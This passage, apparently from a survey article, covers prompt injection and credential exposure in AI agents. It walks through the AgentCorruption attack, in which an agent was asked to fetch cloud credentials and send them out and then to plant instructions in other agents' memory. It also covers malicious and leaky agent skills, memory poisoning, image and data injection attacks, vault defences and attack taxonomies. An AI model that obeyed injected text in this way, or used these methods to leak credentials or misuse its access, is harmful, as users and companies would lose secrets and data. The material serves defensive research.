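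| Context window | Keys that a user pasted in or a program printed | A way to send text out |
| Browser sessions | Cookies for accounts where the user is logged in | Control of the browser |
| Cloud metadata service | Temporary credentials for the agent's cloud account | A tool that sends web requests or runs commands |

Many developers keep keys in a plain text file named .env. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tools, points out that a tool usually can't see the user's request unless the agent passes it along. But the tool inherits the agent's access to the file system, so it can open the .env file. Storing a key in an environment variable keeps it out of the source code, but programs the agent starts normally inherit the variable too.

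A key in the context window is the most exposed, because the model has already read it. The attacker only needs a way to send it out, such as an email tool or an image that loads automatically.

An agent in a browser can use a user's logged-in accounts without reading the session cookies. Perplexity's Comet assistant did this when it opened the user's Gmail to get a one-time login code.

A program running on a rented cloud machine often needs access to other services in the same account. Instead of storing a permanent key on the machine, the developer gives the machine a role, which is a named set of permissions. The program then requests temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service, which it reaches at an internal web address. This avoids leaving keys in files, but the service has no way to distinguish between requests from the developer's code and requests from an agent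 following a stranger's instructions.

### The five-stage exposure chain

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe how a credential gets from a user or developer to an attacker. Suppose a developer pastes a GitHub access token into a chat so that an agent can file bug reports:

1. **Introduction.** A reusable secret enters a message, a prompt template, a source file or a tool's configuration. Here it is the pasted token.
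2. **Propagation.** The software copies the token into the model's context, the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error reports.
3. **Trigger.** Something asks for the token or for an action that uses it. This can be an injected instruction, a malicious tool's response or an ordinary mistake by the model.
4. **Execution.** The token has broad permissions, so GitHub accepts requests to read private code, delete it or publish it.
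5. **Persistence.** The token is a long-lived bearer token, so it keeps working for the thief outside the original agent and session.

Prompt injection comes in only at the third stage, where it is one of several causes. Kenney and colleagues argue that good design can eliminate the first two stages, because a secret that never enters the model's context can't spread from there. The last two stages need other measures, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation its permissions allow.

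There is plenty of evidence for the first stage, but it has little to do with agents. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which found about 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024, 25% more than the year before. They caution that this is a vendor's count and that a detected key may no longer have worked. They also cite a June 2024 incident in which the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications. Hugging Face advised the affected users to replace their credentials. The incident didn't involve a model disclosing secrets.

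### AgentCorruption: from one chatbot to a whole account

In October 2026 the security company Zenity published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS). *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a person who could chat with one public agent could use it to reach every AgentCore agent in the same account and region.

Each agent on AgentCore runs in its own small virtual machine, which is supposed to isolate it from the others. The machine has a metadata service that issues temporary credentials for the agent's role. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a standard web request tool. They asked it in the chat to fetch the credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. An agent with a tool for running commands did the same.

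This direct prompt injection needed no hidden text or long deception. The AgentDojo results of 2024 had suggested that models might resist requests for secrets, but Zenity's result is a reason not to rely on that. A request to fetch an internal address may look like routine technical work, even though it returns a credential.

The stolen credentials also worked outside the platform, so the researchers could continue from their own computer without the agent. They consisted of an access key, a secret key and a session token, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026). The researchers' access depended on the agent's role, and the role AWS attached by default covered all AgentCore resources in the region.

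| Permission in the default role | What the researchers could do with it |
|---|---|
| List log groups | Find every agent in the region and its memory store |
| Read stored software images | Download the agents' source code and anything packed with it |
| Invoke agents | Use internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| List users, sessions and events | Read other people's private conversations |
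| Create and delete events | Alter conversation histories and long-term memory |
| Read secrets | Obtain API keys and login secrets for connected services |

The last permission let a thief use the temporary AWS credentials to get API keys as well. The AWS credentials would have expired within hours, but the API keys could belong to other companies' services and might stay valid for months.

The researchers also used write access to memory to add entries to other agents' long-term memory. The entries told those agents to visit an address the attacker controlled before each answer and follow the instructions there. They remained after the stolen credentials expired, and a user would have gone on talking to what seemed to be the company's own agent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that poisoned memory also featured among four attacks on agents that different teams published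 within ten days in July.

AgentCorruption doesn't quite follow the order in Kenney and colleagues' chain, because the injected request came first and the platform supplied the credential in response. Nobody had pasted a key into a prompt or left one in a file, so a company that had removed all secrets from its prompts and code would still have been exposed.

### Amazon's response

Zenity reported the access to the metadata service on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. On 14 February, AWS moved AgentCore to a newer version of the metadata service, which requires a program to obtain a session token before requesting credentials. A tool that can only fetch web pages can't obtain the token, but an agent able to run commands could in principle request both the token and the credentials.

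AWS took longer to change the role. It told Zenity in February that it was working on the cause, and in April it closed the first report as "informative". When Zenity checked on 22 June, more than five months after reporting the role, its permissions hadn't changed. By 29 September, the role no longer allowed an agent to invoke other agents, read private conversations or retrieve stored secrets. Zenity doesn't know exactly when AWS made the change.

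AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. Cornelißen quotes a spokesperson who told two news outlets that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". That may be literally true, because metadata services exist to hand out credentials and any customer can read a role's permissions. But customers tend to keep defaults, and this default made the isolation between the virtual machines largely irrelevant. AWS has since removed the most dangerous permissions, which suggests that customers didn't need them by default.

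Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, separately found a similar flaw in AgentCore's starter toolkit for setting up agents quickly. The toolkit automatically created roles with privileges across the whole account. According to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, AWS's documentation has described these roles as intended for development and testing since that disclosure. Companies that had already deployed agents with these roles might easily have missed the change. In September, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported two more vulnerabilities, both in AgentCore's software development kit, that could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach AWS credentials.

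All of these findings come from security companies, most of which sell protection for such systems, and Zenity's researchers attacked an agent they had built themselves. It is unknown how many real companies had a public agent with a suitable tool and the default role, though that role was the platform's standard setting.

### Leaks in agent skills

AgentCorruption was a deliberate attack on one platform. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills from the marketplace SkillsMP to find out how often credentials leak from ordinary add-ons. (Meta-SecAlign's first author is a different Chen.) A skill is a package that teaches an agent a new job. It usually combines written instructions, which go into the context window, with scripts that the agent can run. Many agents run skills directly on the user's computer, where the scripts can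 read local keys and settings.

Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that SkillsMP had on 12 February 2026. They searched the skills' text and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran these with Claude Code in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, each marked so that they could trace it.

Each candidate skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task that also had it process outside content with an injected request for credentials. The researchers looked for the fake credentials in network traffic, in unexpected files, and in the output of the agent or its programs. They flagged a skill if it leaked credentials at least once in the attacked runs or at least twice in the ordinary ones. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 flagged skills to decide whether each leak was accidental, malicious,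 or a declared and necessary use of the credential.

| When the credential appeared | Accidental leak | Malicious skill | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under injected text, but not reliably in normal use | 237 | 0 | 0 |
| In normal use and under injected text | 19 | 72 | 0 |
| In normal use, but not under injected text | 181 | 11 | 907 |
| Total | 437 | 83 | 907 |

Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials, which would imply about 5,200 in the whole marketplace. The leak was accidental in 84% of the 520. Attackers can still exploit accidental leaks, and more than half of the accidental cases leaked reliably only when someone injected an instruction.

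A leak could consist of a key appearing in the agent's own output, so the 237 cases don't mean that an attacker would have received 237 credentials. This was by far the most common route, affecting 394 of the 520 skills. Only 68 skills sent credentials to a server that an attacker controlled. Chen and colleagues also report that 466 skills leaked credentials "during normal execution". This figure presumably includes runs with injected text, because otherwise it would conflict with the 237 skills that seldom or never leaked without it.

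#### Accidental leaks

The 437 skills with accidental leaks had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) involved programs printing sensitive information. Programmers often add print statements to check that their code works and then forget to remove them. The output normally appears on the developer's screen, but an agent's software adds it to the model's context window, so a forgotten print statement can expose a working token to the model. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones. Anyone who could get the agent to repeat its earlier output could obtain both.

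Another 249 issues, in 107 skills, were credentials written directly into the code or documentation. Anyone who downloads the skill can read these, so stealing them doesn't require prompt injection. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted development, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude in the project's history. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants are spreading bad habits. They may be right, but people who write skills for AI agents probably use AI for most of their code, including code without exposed credentials.

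Developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases after Chen and colleagues reported them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made of the projects. The owner of a published key therefore has to cancel it and issue a new one, not just delete it from the original project.

#### Malicious skills

The 83 malicious skills were mostly conventional malware in a new format. Of these, 55 could give an attacker remote control of the computer, 34 disguised their code, and 16 targeted credentials directly. Some did more than one of these. One skill advertised weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address.

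Such a skill doesn't need instructions that persuade the model to steal credentials, because its script steals them when the agent runs it. Only 16 of the 520 affected skills relied on written instructions alone. The study is good evidence that agents expose credentials in many ways, but not all of its cases count as prompt injection. It covers only one marketplace, which has since removed all 83 malicious skills.

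### Harvesting and abuse

In their taxonomy of malicious tools, Hu and colleagues distinguish *credential harvesting* from *credential abuse*. Harvesting means searching for credentials, specifically in the .env file. Abuse means using the harvested credentials for requests the user didn't authorise. Their example is a tool that makes huge numbers of calls to a paid service, which can use up the victim's quota or run up a large bill. They list sending the file to the attacker as a separate behaviour, so a tool can abuse a key without the key leaving the victim's computer.

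Separating the theft of a key from its abuse is useful because the two stages call for different defences. Blocking unknown outside addresses may stop a thief from collecting a key, but it does not stop a tool from using the key to call the service it belongs to. Hu and colleagues classify both behaviours as breaches of confidentiality, although the examples of abuse mainly involve money and lost service.

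*MalTool* also suggests that such tools are cheap to produce. Its software prompts a coding model to write a tool with a given malicious behaviour, checks that the result works and differs from earlier ones, and tries again if it doesn't. A successful tool cost between 1.3 cents with GPT-4o and 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. Hu and colleagues generated 1,300 malicious tools and hid malicious functions in 5,727 real ones. Existing scanners missed many of these tools and flagged many harmless ones.

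Prompt injection is secondary here because the tool's code does the harm, though the attacker can put an instruction in the tool's description to make the agent pick it over other tools. Hu and colleagues also define abuse as misusing credentials that a tool has first harvested. With prompt injection, an attacker can skip the harvesting and tell the agent to use the access it already has.

### Vaults: keeping the secret away from the model

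The most direct defence against harvesting is to keep the secret out of the agent's reach. Kenney and colleagues, who work for the company Corvic AI, describe how its product Corvic Security Vault does this:

1. An administrator stores the credential in the vault and links it to one service, such as GitHub's programming interface. The resulting record is called a connector.
2. The agent's code receives the connector's name, but not the credential.
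3. When the agent needs the service, its code sends a request that names the connector.
4. Trusted software outside the agent's sandbox checks the destination. If it is the one on record, the software adds the credential to the request.
5. The agent gets the service's answer.

An injected instruction to reveal the key fails here because the model does not have it. Instructions to search the computer for the key or to send an authenticated request to the attacker's server should also fail.

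On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested this with two connectors, one for GitHub and one for a service that provides economic data. They wrote down in advance what each of 16 probes should show, and all 16 turned out as expected:

- A request to GitHub succeeded, which showed that the vault was supplying a credential. Without this check, a sandbox with no network connection could have passed the other tests.
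- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognisable credential, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed.
- Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no trace of a credential.
- OpenAI's interface rejected requests as unauthenticated, so the vault hadn't sent it the GitHub credential.
- Requests to the metadata services of Amazon and Google timed out.

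Given the last result, an agent in this sandbox couldn't have fetched cloud credentials the way Zenity's agent did in AgentCorruption. On a platform that leaves the metadata service open, a vault would protect the stored keys but not the agent's own cloud identity.

The economic data service rejected the vault's request because the vault had put the key in a header, while the service expected it in the web address. No credential leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored the failure separately from the security probes. Somebody has to configure every connector correctly, and when one doesn't work, people will be tempted by convenient alternatives such as pasting the key into the chat.

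These results are promising, but they come from a small test that a vendor ran on its own product. The researchers used fixed probes to check whether the secret could be found, and didn't inject any instructions. This is a reasonable way to test a vault, but it can't show how often an attacker would succeed against an agent that uses one. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run a benchmark such as AgentDojo or InjecAgent on a system with a vault.

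### Short-lived tokens and narrow permissions

A vault makes credential theft less likely, and limiting how long a credential works and what it can do reduces the damage if it is stolen. There seem to be no controlled measurements of how much either precaution helps agents, but AgentCorruption gives some indication.

The credentials Zenity obtained were already short-lived, but hours were enough to download code, read conversations and collect longer-lived keys, because an attacker can automate all of this. The short lifetime would have helped against someone who found the credentials in an old log a week later. It wouldn't have removed the false memories planted in the meantime, and an attacker who could still talk to the agent could have asked for new credentials.

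Narrow permissions would have made a larger difference. Cornelißen explains that the same request would still have obtained the agent's credentials, but a role restricted to that agent would have confined the damage to it. AWS appears to be moving in this direction. It previewed separate identities for individual agents at its December 2026 conference, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*.

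Narrow permissions take work to set up and can interfere with an agent's work. A developer has to know in advance which permissions an agent will need, which is difficult when the agent is meant to handle unexpected requests. Broad defaults, like those in AgentCore's starter toolkit, let people get a first version running quickly. Kenney and colleagues recommend intermediate steps, such as separate identities for reading and writing, and tokens tied to the individual user instead of a shared administrator account.

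### Misusing a credential the agent never sees

Suppose a company puts its GitHub token in a vault and gives an agent a connector that can read and change all of its repositories. A stranger files a bug report containing an instruction to copy a private file into a public pull request. The agent follows it:

1. It asks for the private file through the GitHub connector. The destination is correct, so the vault adds the token and GitHub returns the file.
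2. It asks to create a public pull request containing the file. The destination is correct again, so the vault adds the token and GitHub publishes the file.

The vault worked as intended, since the model never saw the token and no other website received it, but the private file is now public. The GitHub MCP demonstration of 2025 had the same result, and the attacker there didn't need to know the token either. The agent is a confused deputy, meaning a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority, and this can happen even when it has no way to reveal the credential.

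Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. By their estimate, the vault cuts the risk from secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but it cuts the risk from indirect prompt injection only from 25 to 12, and the risk from connectors with too many permissions from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but their order makes sense because hiding a token doesn't change which requests the service will accept with it.

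Stopping the second request in the example requires a check on the action itself. The token could lack permission to write to public repositories. Ordinary software outside the model could compare each request with what this user is allowed to do, or a person could have to approve anything that publishes, deletes or transfers. However, the agent may have to publish code as part of its job, people grow careless about approvals, and policy checks can miss attacks, as they did in AgentPI.

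A vault also protects only the secrets stored in it. If a service issues a new credential in reply to an authorised request and the reply goes back to the agent, the new secret enters the context window, as Comet's one-time code did. Kenney and colleagues didn't test two of the more likely ways around a vault: using browser tools, and capturing a login token when a service renews it.

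## 2026: the categories into which researchers sort the attacks

In all the attacks described so far, a model follows text it shouldn't, but they have little else in common. Some require a copy of the model and others only an email address, and a defence against one may not work against another. In 2026 several teams tried to sort the attacks and divided them in quite different ways.

### How attackers produce and deliver the text

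Besides their 41 papers on defences, Wang and colleagues collected 37 on attacks, using Google Scholar searches that ended on 20 October 2025. They included attacks on plain models and on single applications such as translators, because such attacks can often work on agents too. They sort the attacks mainly by how the attacker produces the text.

| Method | Papers | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
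|---|---|---|---|
| Manual template | 16 | Writes the text by hand | Usually just a way to place the text |
| LLM generation | 3 | Has another model write the text | A second model |
| Structural encoding | 4 | Puts the request in a form that filters misread, such as a code or an unusual file layout | A form that the target model can still read |
| Gradient search | 6 | Calculates which changes to the text would help most | The model's weights |
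| Genetic or sampling search | 8 | Tries many versions and develops the best ones | Repeated attempts with some feedback |

The first three methods account for 23 papers and the two kinds of automated search for 14. A gradient search calculates how each small change to the text would affect the probability of the answer the attacker wants, makes a promising change, and repeats. The resulting text often looks like gibberish. The search requires the model's weights, so attackers can run it on open models but not on closed ones such as GPT and Claude, whose weights are secret.

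In nine of the 37 papers, the attacker has "white-box" access, meaning they can see or alter the model's internals. In the other 28, the attacker has "black-box" access and may see the model's answers, or only whether an attempt succeeded. If the target is an agent, a black-box attacker may also learn from side effects, such as log entries or the commands the agent ran.

Wang and colleagues count 17 papers on direct injection and 20 on indirect injection. They also name a third route, the supply chain, in which the attacker plants text in a document store or in training data. The first two counts already cover all 37 papers, so Wang and colleagues evidently counted the supply-chain papers as direct or indirect injection.

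The attack text is hidden in 27 papers, in one of four ways:

- In 11 papers, an automated search produces text with no obvious meaning.
- In 10, the text blends into a mass of other material, such as logs or retrieved documents.
- In three, the attacker encodes it, for example in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.
- In three, people can't see it but the agent can read it.

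"Hidden" here describes both strings of gibberish, which people can see but not understand, and white text, which they can read once they find it.

These figures measure what researchers chose to study, not what attackers do. The 2025 attacks on products mostly used hand-written text. Wang and colleagues found that researchers tested defences mainly against templates, even though over a third of the attack papers used automated search. The adaptive attacks on 12 defences in 2025 showed how misleading such tests can be.

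### Nine dimensions of an attack

Wang and colleagues mostly classify the attacker's side of an attack. Chang and colleagues also cover the user's task and the surrounding system. Their scheme has nine dimensions with two categories each, and they included a dimension only if the choice between its categories affects which defences can work or what those defences need to observe.

One dimension, the *source label*, records whether the system's own policy trusts the place the text came from. A company might trust email from employees but not from outsiders, so an attacker inside the company would get past a defence that restricts only outside email. Another dimension, *fragmentation*, describes whether the attack is split across several pieces of text. In an attack on the coding agent Devin, one web page got the agent to share its files on a local server, and a second page got it to open that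 server to the internet. A detector that checks each page separately could miss this attack.

Two more distinguish aspects of visibility that Wang and colleagues combine. *Presentation visibility* depends on whether the user's normal view shows the text, and *instruction interpretability* on whether a person who saw it would understand it. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to reply only with the word "APPROVED". The instruction is hidden but easy to understand if it is in a comment in the page's code. If it is encoded in Base64 in the middle of the page, users can see it but would have to decode it to understand it.

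*Conditionality* is whether an injected instruction applies only when a condition is met, as in "if the user asks for a recipe, answer in rhyme" rather than just "answer in rhyme". This matters for MELON because the harmless request in its second run may not meet the condition. *Agent state modification* means changing what the agent keeps for future tasks, such as its memories, skills or settings. An instruction to save a preference for rhyming answers would do this.

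Two dimensions describe how the attack relates to the user's task. *Topic relation* is whether the injected instruction concerns the same subject as the task. If the user wants a summary of an invoice, an instruction to advertise an unrelated product is off-topic, while an instruction to report a lower total is on-topic. *Original-task completion* is whether the attacker intends the user's task to succeed. If the user asks the agent to send a report to a supervisor, an instruction to send it only to the attacker disrupts the task, while an instruction to send it to both preserves it.

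The last dimension is the *intended effect*. Some attacks change which actions the agent takes, for instance by making it pay an invoice the user only wanted summarised. Others change only the content of an action, such as the amount or recipient of a payment the user did request. In the AgentPI tests, Progent and MELON worked well only against the first kind.

### Classifying an attack on Copilot's memory

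Chang and colleagues label six publicly documented attacks. One of them, by Johann Rehberger, targets the long-term memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The user asks Copilot to summarize a document about Albert Einstein that contains the attacker's instruction. Copilot writes the summary and asks whether it was helpful. When the user answers yes or no, Copilot saves a malicious instruction to its memory, and that instruction influences later answers containing the user's secrets.

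| Dimension | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted source | The system doesn't trust the document |
| Fragmentation | Single payload | One document contains the whole attack |
| Presentation visibility | Visible | The text appears in the document |
| Instruction interpretability | Directly interpretable | A reader needs no decoding |
| Conditionality | Conditional | The attack waits for the user's reply |
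| Agent state modification | Agent modifying | Copilot saves the instruction to memory |
| Topic relation | Off-topic | The attack has nothing to do with Einstein |
| Intended effect | Content only | The attack changes what later answers contain |
| Original-task completion | Task preserving | The user still gets the summary |

The label is "content only", even though the user never asked Copilot to save anything, because the labelling rules exclude actions that only change the agent's memory. Presumably they are excluded because another dimension already covers them.

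Other labels depend on how broadly a topic is defined. Under Chang and colleagues' rules, booking a hotel and booking a flight are different topics, although both are travel. In one test case, the user asked an agent to pay a bill and the attacker wanted it to transfer money to another account. The human label was "off-topic", but a GPT-5.6 model labelled the attack "on-topic" because both requests involved a payment.

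### Gaps in the benchmarks

Chang and colleagues then applied the scheme to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Nine dimensions with two categories each give 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, too many to cover fully, so they looked at two dimensions at a time. The 36 pairs of dimensions have four combinations each, or 144 in total, and 19 of these (13%) appeared in none of the nine benchmarks.

Most of the gaps are among attacks that take more work to set up. Each dimension has one category that demands more of the attacker or the system, such as "hidden", "conditional" or "agent modifying". Of the 36 combinations that pair two such categories, 15 (42%) were untested. Large datasets can also lack variety. LLMail-Inject, which comes from a public competition to attack an email assistant, has 208,095 different attack texts but only four scenarios.

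The 13% figure probably understates the problem for any particular defence, because a combination counts as tested if it appears in any of the nine benchmarks, and few researchers test a defence on all nine.

To see whether such gaps matter, Chang and colleagues paired each of 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's Workspace with a randomly chosen attack. They then had a model rewrite each case to make the attack conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted all 40 original attacks, but seven of the 40 rewritten ones (17.5%) succeeded.

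| Protection | Success of rewritten attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 |
| MELON | 20 |
| DeBERTa, a small detector | 7.5 |
| PromptArmor, which uses an LLM to remove injections | 7.5 |
| CaMeL | 2.5 |

PromptArmor did best overall because the agent still completed 90% of the user tasks, compared with 40% for DeBERTa and 27.5% for CaMeL. MELON's result differs from that of no defence by only one attack out of 40. The rewriting also changed three properties at once and could alter the user's task, so the experiment can't show which change helped the attacker. It does show that a defence can stop every familiar attack and still be weak against slightly different ones.

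Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reached a similar conclusion with a different scheme. They ignore the attacker's goal and how the text arrives, and sort attacks by how the attacker constructs the text to make the model comply. Their six classes, which can occur together, are:

- giving or overriding an instruction;
- imitating a trusted format, such as a system message;
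- obscuring the words;
- giving a reason to comply, such as urgency or a claim of authority;
- placing the request in a fictional or altered situation;
- restricting the form of the answer, for instance by forbidding a refusal.

AgentDojo covers four of these classes and InjecAgent two. In a sample of 4,000 texts by attackers in LLMail-Inject, who faced working defences, 76% imitated a trusted format and 69% obscured the words, compared with 35% and 5% in 13 benchmarks. The sample shows which techniques people try against a defended system, but not which ones work, because only about 2% of the competition's distinct attacks succeeded.

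Damianakis and Psounis also compared 44 earlier schemes and found that no two divided the construction of attacks in the same way. A newer scheme can't easily replace them all, since a developer choosing a defence and a tester inventing attacks need different categories.

### Text stored in an agent's memory

An agent's context window is limited, so many agents save facts and preferences for later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants all invoices copied to a certain address. An agent without a memory might leak one invoice, but one with a memory may store the claim as the user's preference and leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

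*Hidden in Memory* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need access to the memory, because the agent writes to it. The stored text can then stay inactive until the user makes a related request. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gives sending an email and scheduling a meeting as examples of requests that could retrieve it.

Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on sequences of AgentDojo tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna. They added the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent work normally. They also had another model improve the text for each memory system, using feedback from trial runs. The table shows the results, in per cent, for sequences within one workplace.

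| Memory system | Original text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed in later tasks | Improved text followed in later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

The systems differ mainly in how they handle text after the agent reads it. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and may drop the instruction. Graphiti stores nearly everything but retrieves short statements about how things are related, which often leave the instruction out.

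A test that ends with the first session can miss most of the damage. With A-MEM, the improved text succeeded in 19% of the tasks in which the agent first read it, but in 44% of later tasks. A long history gives some protection, because the agent may retrieve other memories instead. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent followed the text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora, it still followed the text at least once in 45% of runs.

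Attack text stored in an agent's memory is hard to classify by source. It may arrive in an untrusted email but return as the agent's own memory, which the system may trust. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of defences that mark or filter outside text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing prompt injection defences only partly cover memory attacks.

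The schemes also differ in where they place the agent's memory. Chang and colleagues treat changes to memory as a separate dimension, while Damianakis and Psounis treat memory as one more way of delivering familiar text. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) sorts attacks by delivery, form and spread, and puts memory under spread. A separate dimension seems the most useful for a defender, because deleting the email that carried the attack doesn't remove what the agent has saved.

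### Instructions in images

*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an attacker can put the instruction in an image, because many models accept images as well as text. Agents now read screenshots, receipts and forms, but *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes image attacks as less well understood than text attacks. Its experiments show that adding an image can help a text injection succeed where the text alone fails.

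The injected instruction can even appear in a scene captured by a robot's or self-driving car's camera. According to *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), agents routinely followed the user's written instruction over simple visual cues. To strengthen the attack, the researchers therefore adapted tactics from text injection, such as telling the agent to disregard its earlier instructions.

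In these cases a person could in principle read the instruction. An attacker can also change an image's pixels so slightly that people hardly notice, yet the model processes the image much as if it contained the instruction. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine such changes with a limited text overlay to attack closed models.

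Readable text in a picture fits most schemes well enough, with the picture as another means of delivery. Damianakis and Psounis classify such text by its words, but exclude pixel changes that carry no readable instruction. Ding and colleagues' method uses both text and pixel changes, so Damianakis and Psounis's rule would cover only the text. Chang and colleagues don't distinguish between text, images and sound, but suggest that distinction as a possible tenth dimension.

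### False data without an instruction

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that make the model mistake the attacker's data for data that the system supplied. The attacker's text doesn't have to tell the agent to do anything.

An agent receives an email as a record with several fields. The mail service fills in the sender field, which the agent has reason to trust, but whoever sends the email writes the body. An attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, supposedly from the user's colleague Alice. The software still handles one email, but the model may process it as two and attribute the second to Alice.

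Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary injection formally. Let *f* be the model, *I* its instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *a* the attacker's text, with ⊕ meaning that one text is added to another. An injected instruction works if the model responds almost as though *a* were part of its instructions:

*f*(*I*, *T*, *U* ⊕ *a*) ≈ *f*(*I* ⊕ *a*, *T*, *U*)

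Data injection works if the model responds almost as though *a* were part of the trusted data:

*f*(*I*, *T*, *U* ⊕ *a*) ≈ *f*(*I*, *T* ⊕ *a*, *U*)

SQL injection works in a similar way but requires exact punctuation, whereas attacks on models can succeed without it. GPT-5.2 accepted false records 36% to 43% of the time even when their punctuation didn't match the real format.

Some browser agents give each button on a page a number and click by number. A product review could include a fake "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button, so an agent that clicked it to read more reviews would buy the product instead. In the researchers' tests, this attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, but failed on OpenAI's Atlas, which uses random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

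The attacker has to know how the agent formats its data. The format is public for open-source tools, and for many others the attacker can run the agent and observe it. Formats that exist only on the vendor's servers are harder to discover.

Choi and colleagues added 108 data injection attacks to AgentDojo and tested them on GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without an added defence and 50.0% with a detector that checks incoming text. The detector caught none of the 108. AgentDojo's own injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because those attacks were old and the data attacks were new.

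The strictest version of CaMeL stopped every data attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks, down from 86.5%. Adding random characters to the field names cut the attacks' success rate to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks.

### Whether false data counts as prompt injection

Choi and colleagues call data injection a new category of indirect prompt injection. The attacker has the same access as in other indirect attacks and exploits the same lack of boundaries in the context window.

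Most definitions are narrower. Damianakis and Psounis require that the model treat the attacker's text as an instruction. In the 2023 definition by Liu, Jia and colleagues, the application does the attacker's task instead of the user's, whereas an agent that clicks the wrong button is still trying to do the user's task. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) also describes prompt injection in terms of instructions, but it uses a broader term, "prompt attack", for any attempt to influence an LLM system through adversarial input, which would include data injection.

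Some cases fall in between. In another of Choi and colleagues' attacks, a user tells a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommends. A stranger posts a comment that looks like two comments, the second apparently written by the maintainer and containing a command to run. The second comment's author is false data, but the agent also follows the attacker's instruction, so this is prompt injection even on a narrow definition. The fake button doesn't meet that definition, because nothing in the review tells the agent to buy anything.

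A broad definition is also hard to limit. AgentPI, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, includes attacks that invent a fact, such as a false weather report, to push the agent into the wrong choice. If these count as prompt injection, it is hard to see why an ordinary lie on a web page wouldn't. Choi and colleagues themselves distinguish their attack from one that hides invented experience in a CV, because the screening program doesn't misclassify the invented experience as trusted data.

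The narrow definition is therefore better for counting attacks, with data injection treated as a closely related attack. Someone choosing a defence needs to ask about both, since a product that blocks nearly every injected instruction may let false data through.

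## Papers and incidents counted up to 2026

The choice of definition also affects whether prompt injection counts as the most actively researched attack on LLM applications. In two large reviews, jailbreaking is far ahead among 932 papers on attacks against LLMs, but prompt injection leads among 274 papers on agents and security.

### Jailbreaking leads in 932 papers

Iyer and colleagues took their papers from Promptfoo's LLM Security Database, which lists research on attacks and vulnerabilities. The papers are preprints from 2023 to the first half of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each one and listed every named attack it discussed, except attacks on a model's training. It found none in 69 papers. The other 863 contained 6,366 mentions, which the researchers merged into 2,521 distinct attacks because the same attack often goes by several names. Gemini then sorted nearly all of these into categories.

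| Category | Papers | Mentions | Distinct attacks | Presented as new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 | 2,869 | 1,350 | 628 |
| Prompt injection | 192 | 472 | 267 | 148 |
| Information disclosure | 55 | 101 | 84 | 40 |
| Service disruption | 49 | 134 | 103 | 46 |
| Interfering with how the model generates text | 44 | 82 | 62 | 34 |
| Methods for generating attacks | 606 | 2,465 | 492 | 270 |

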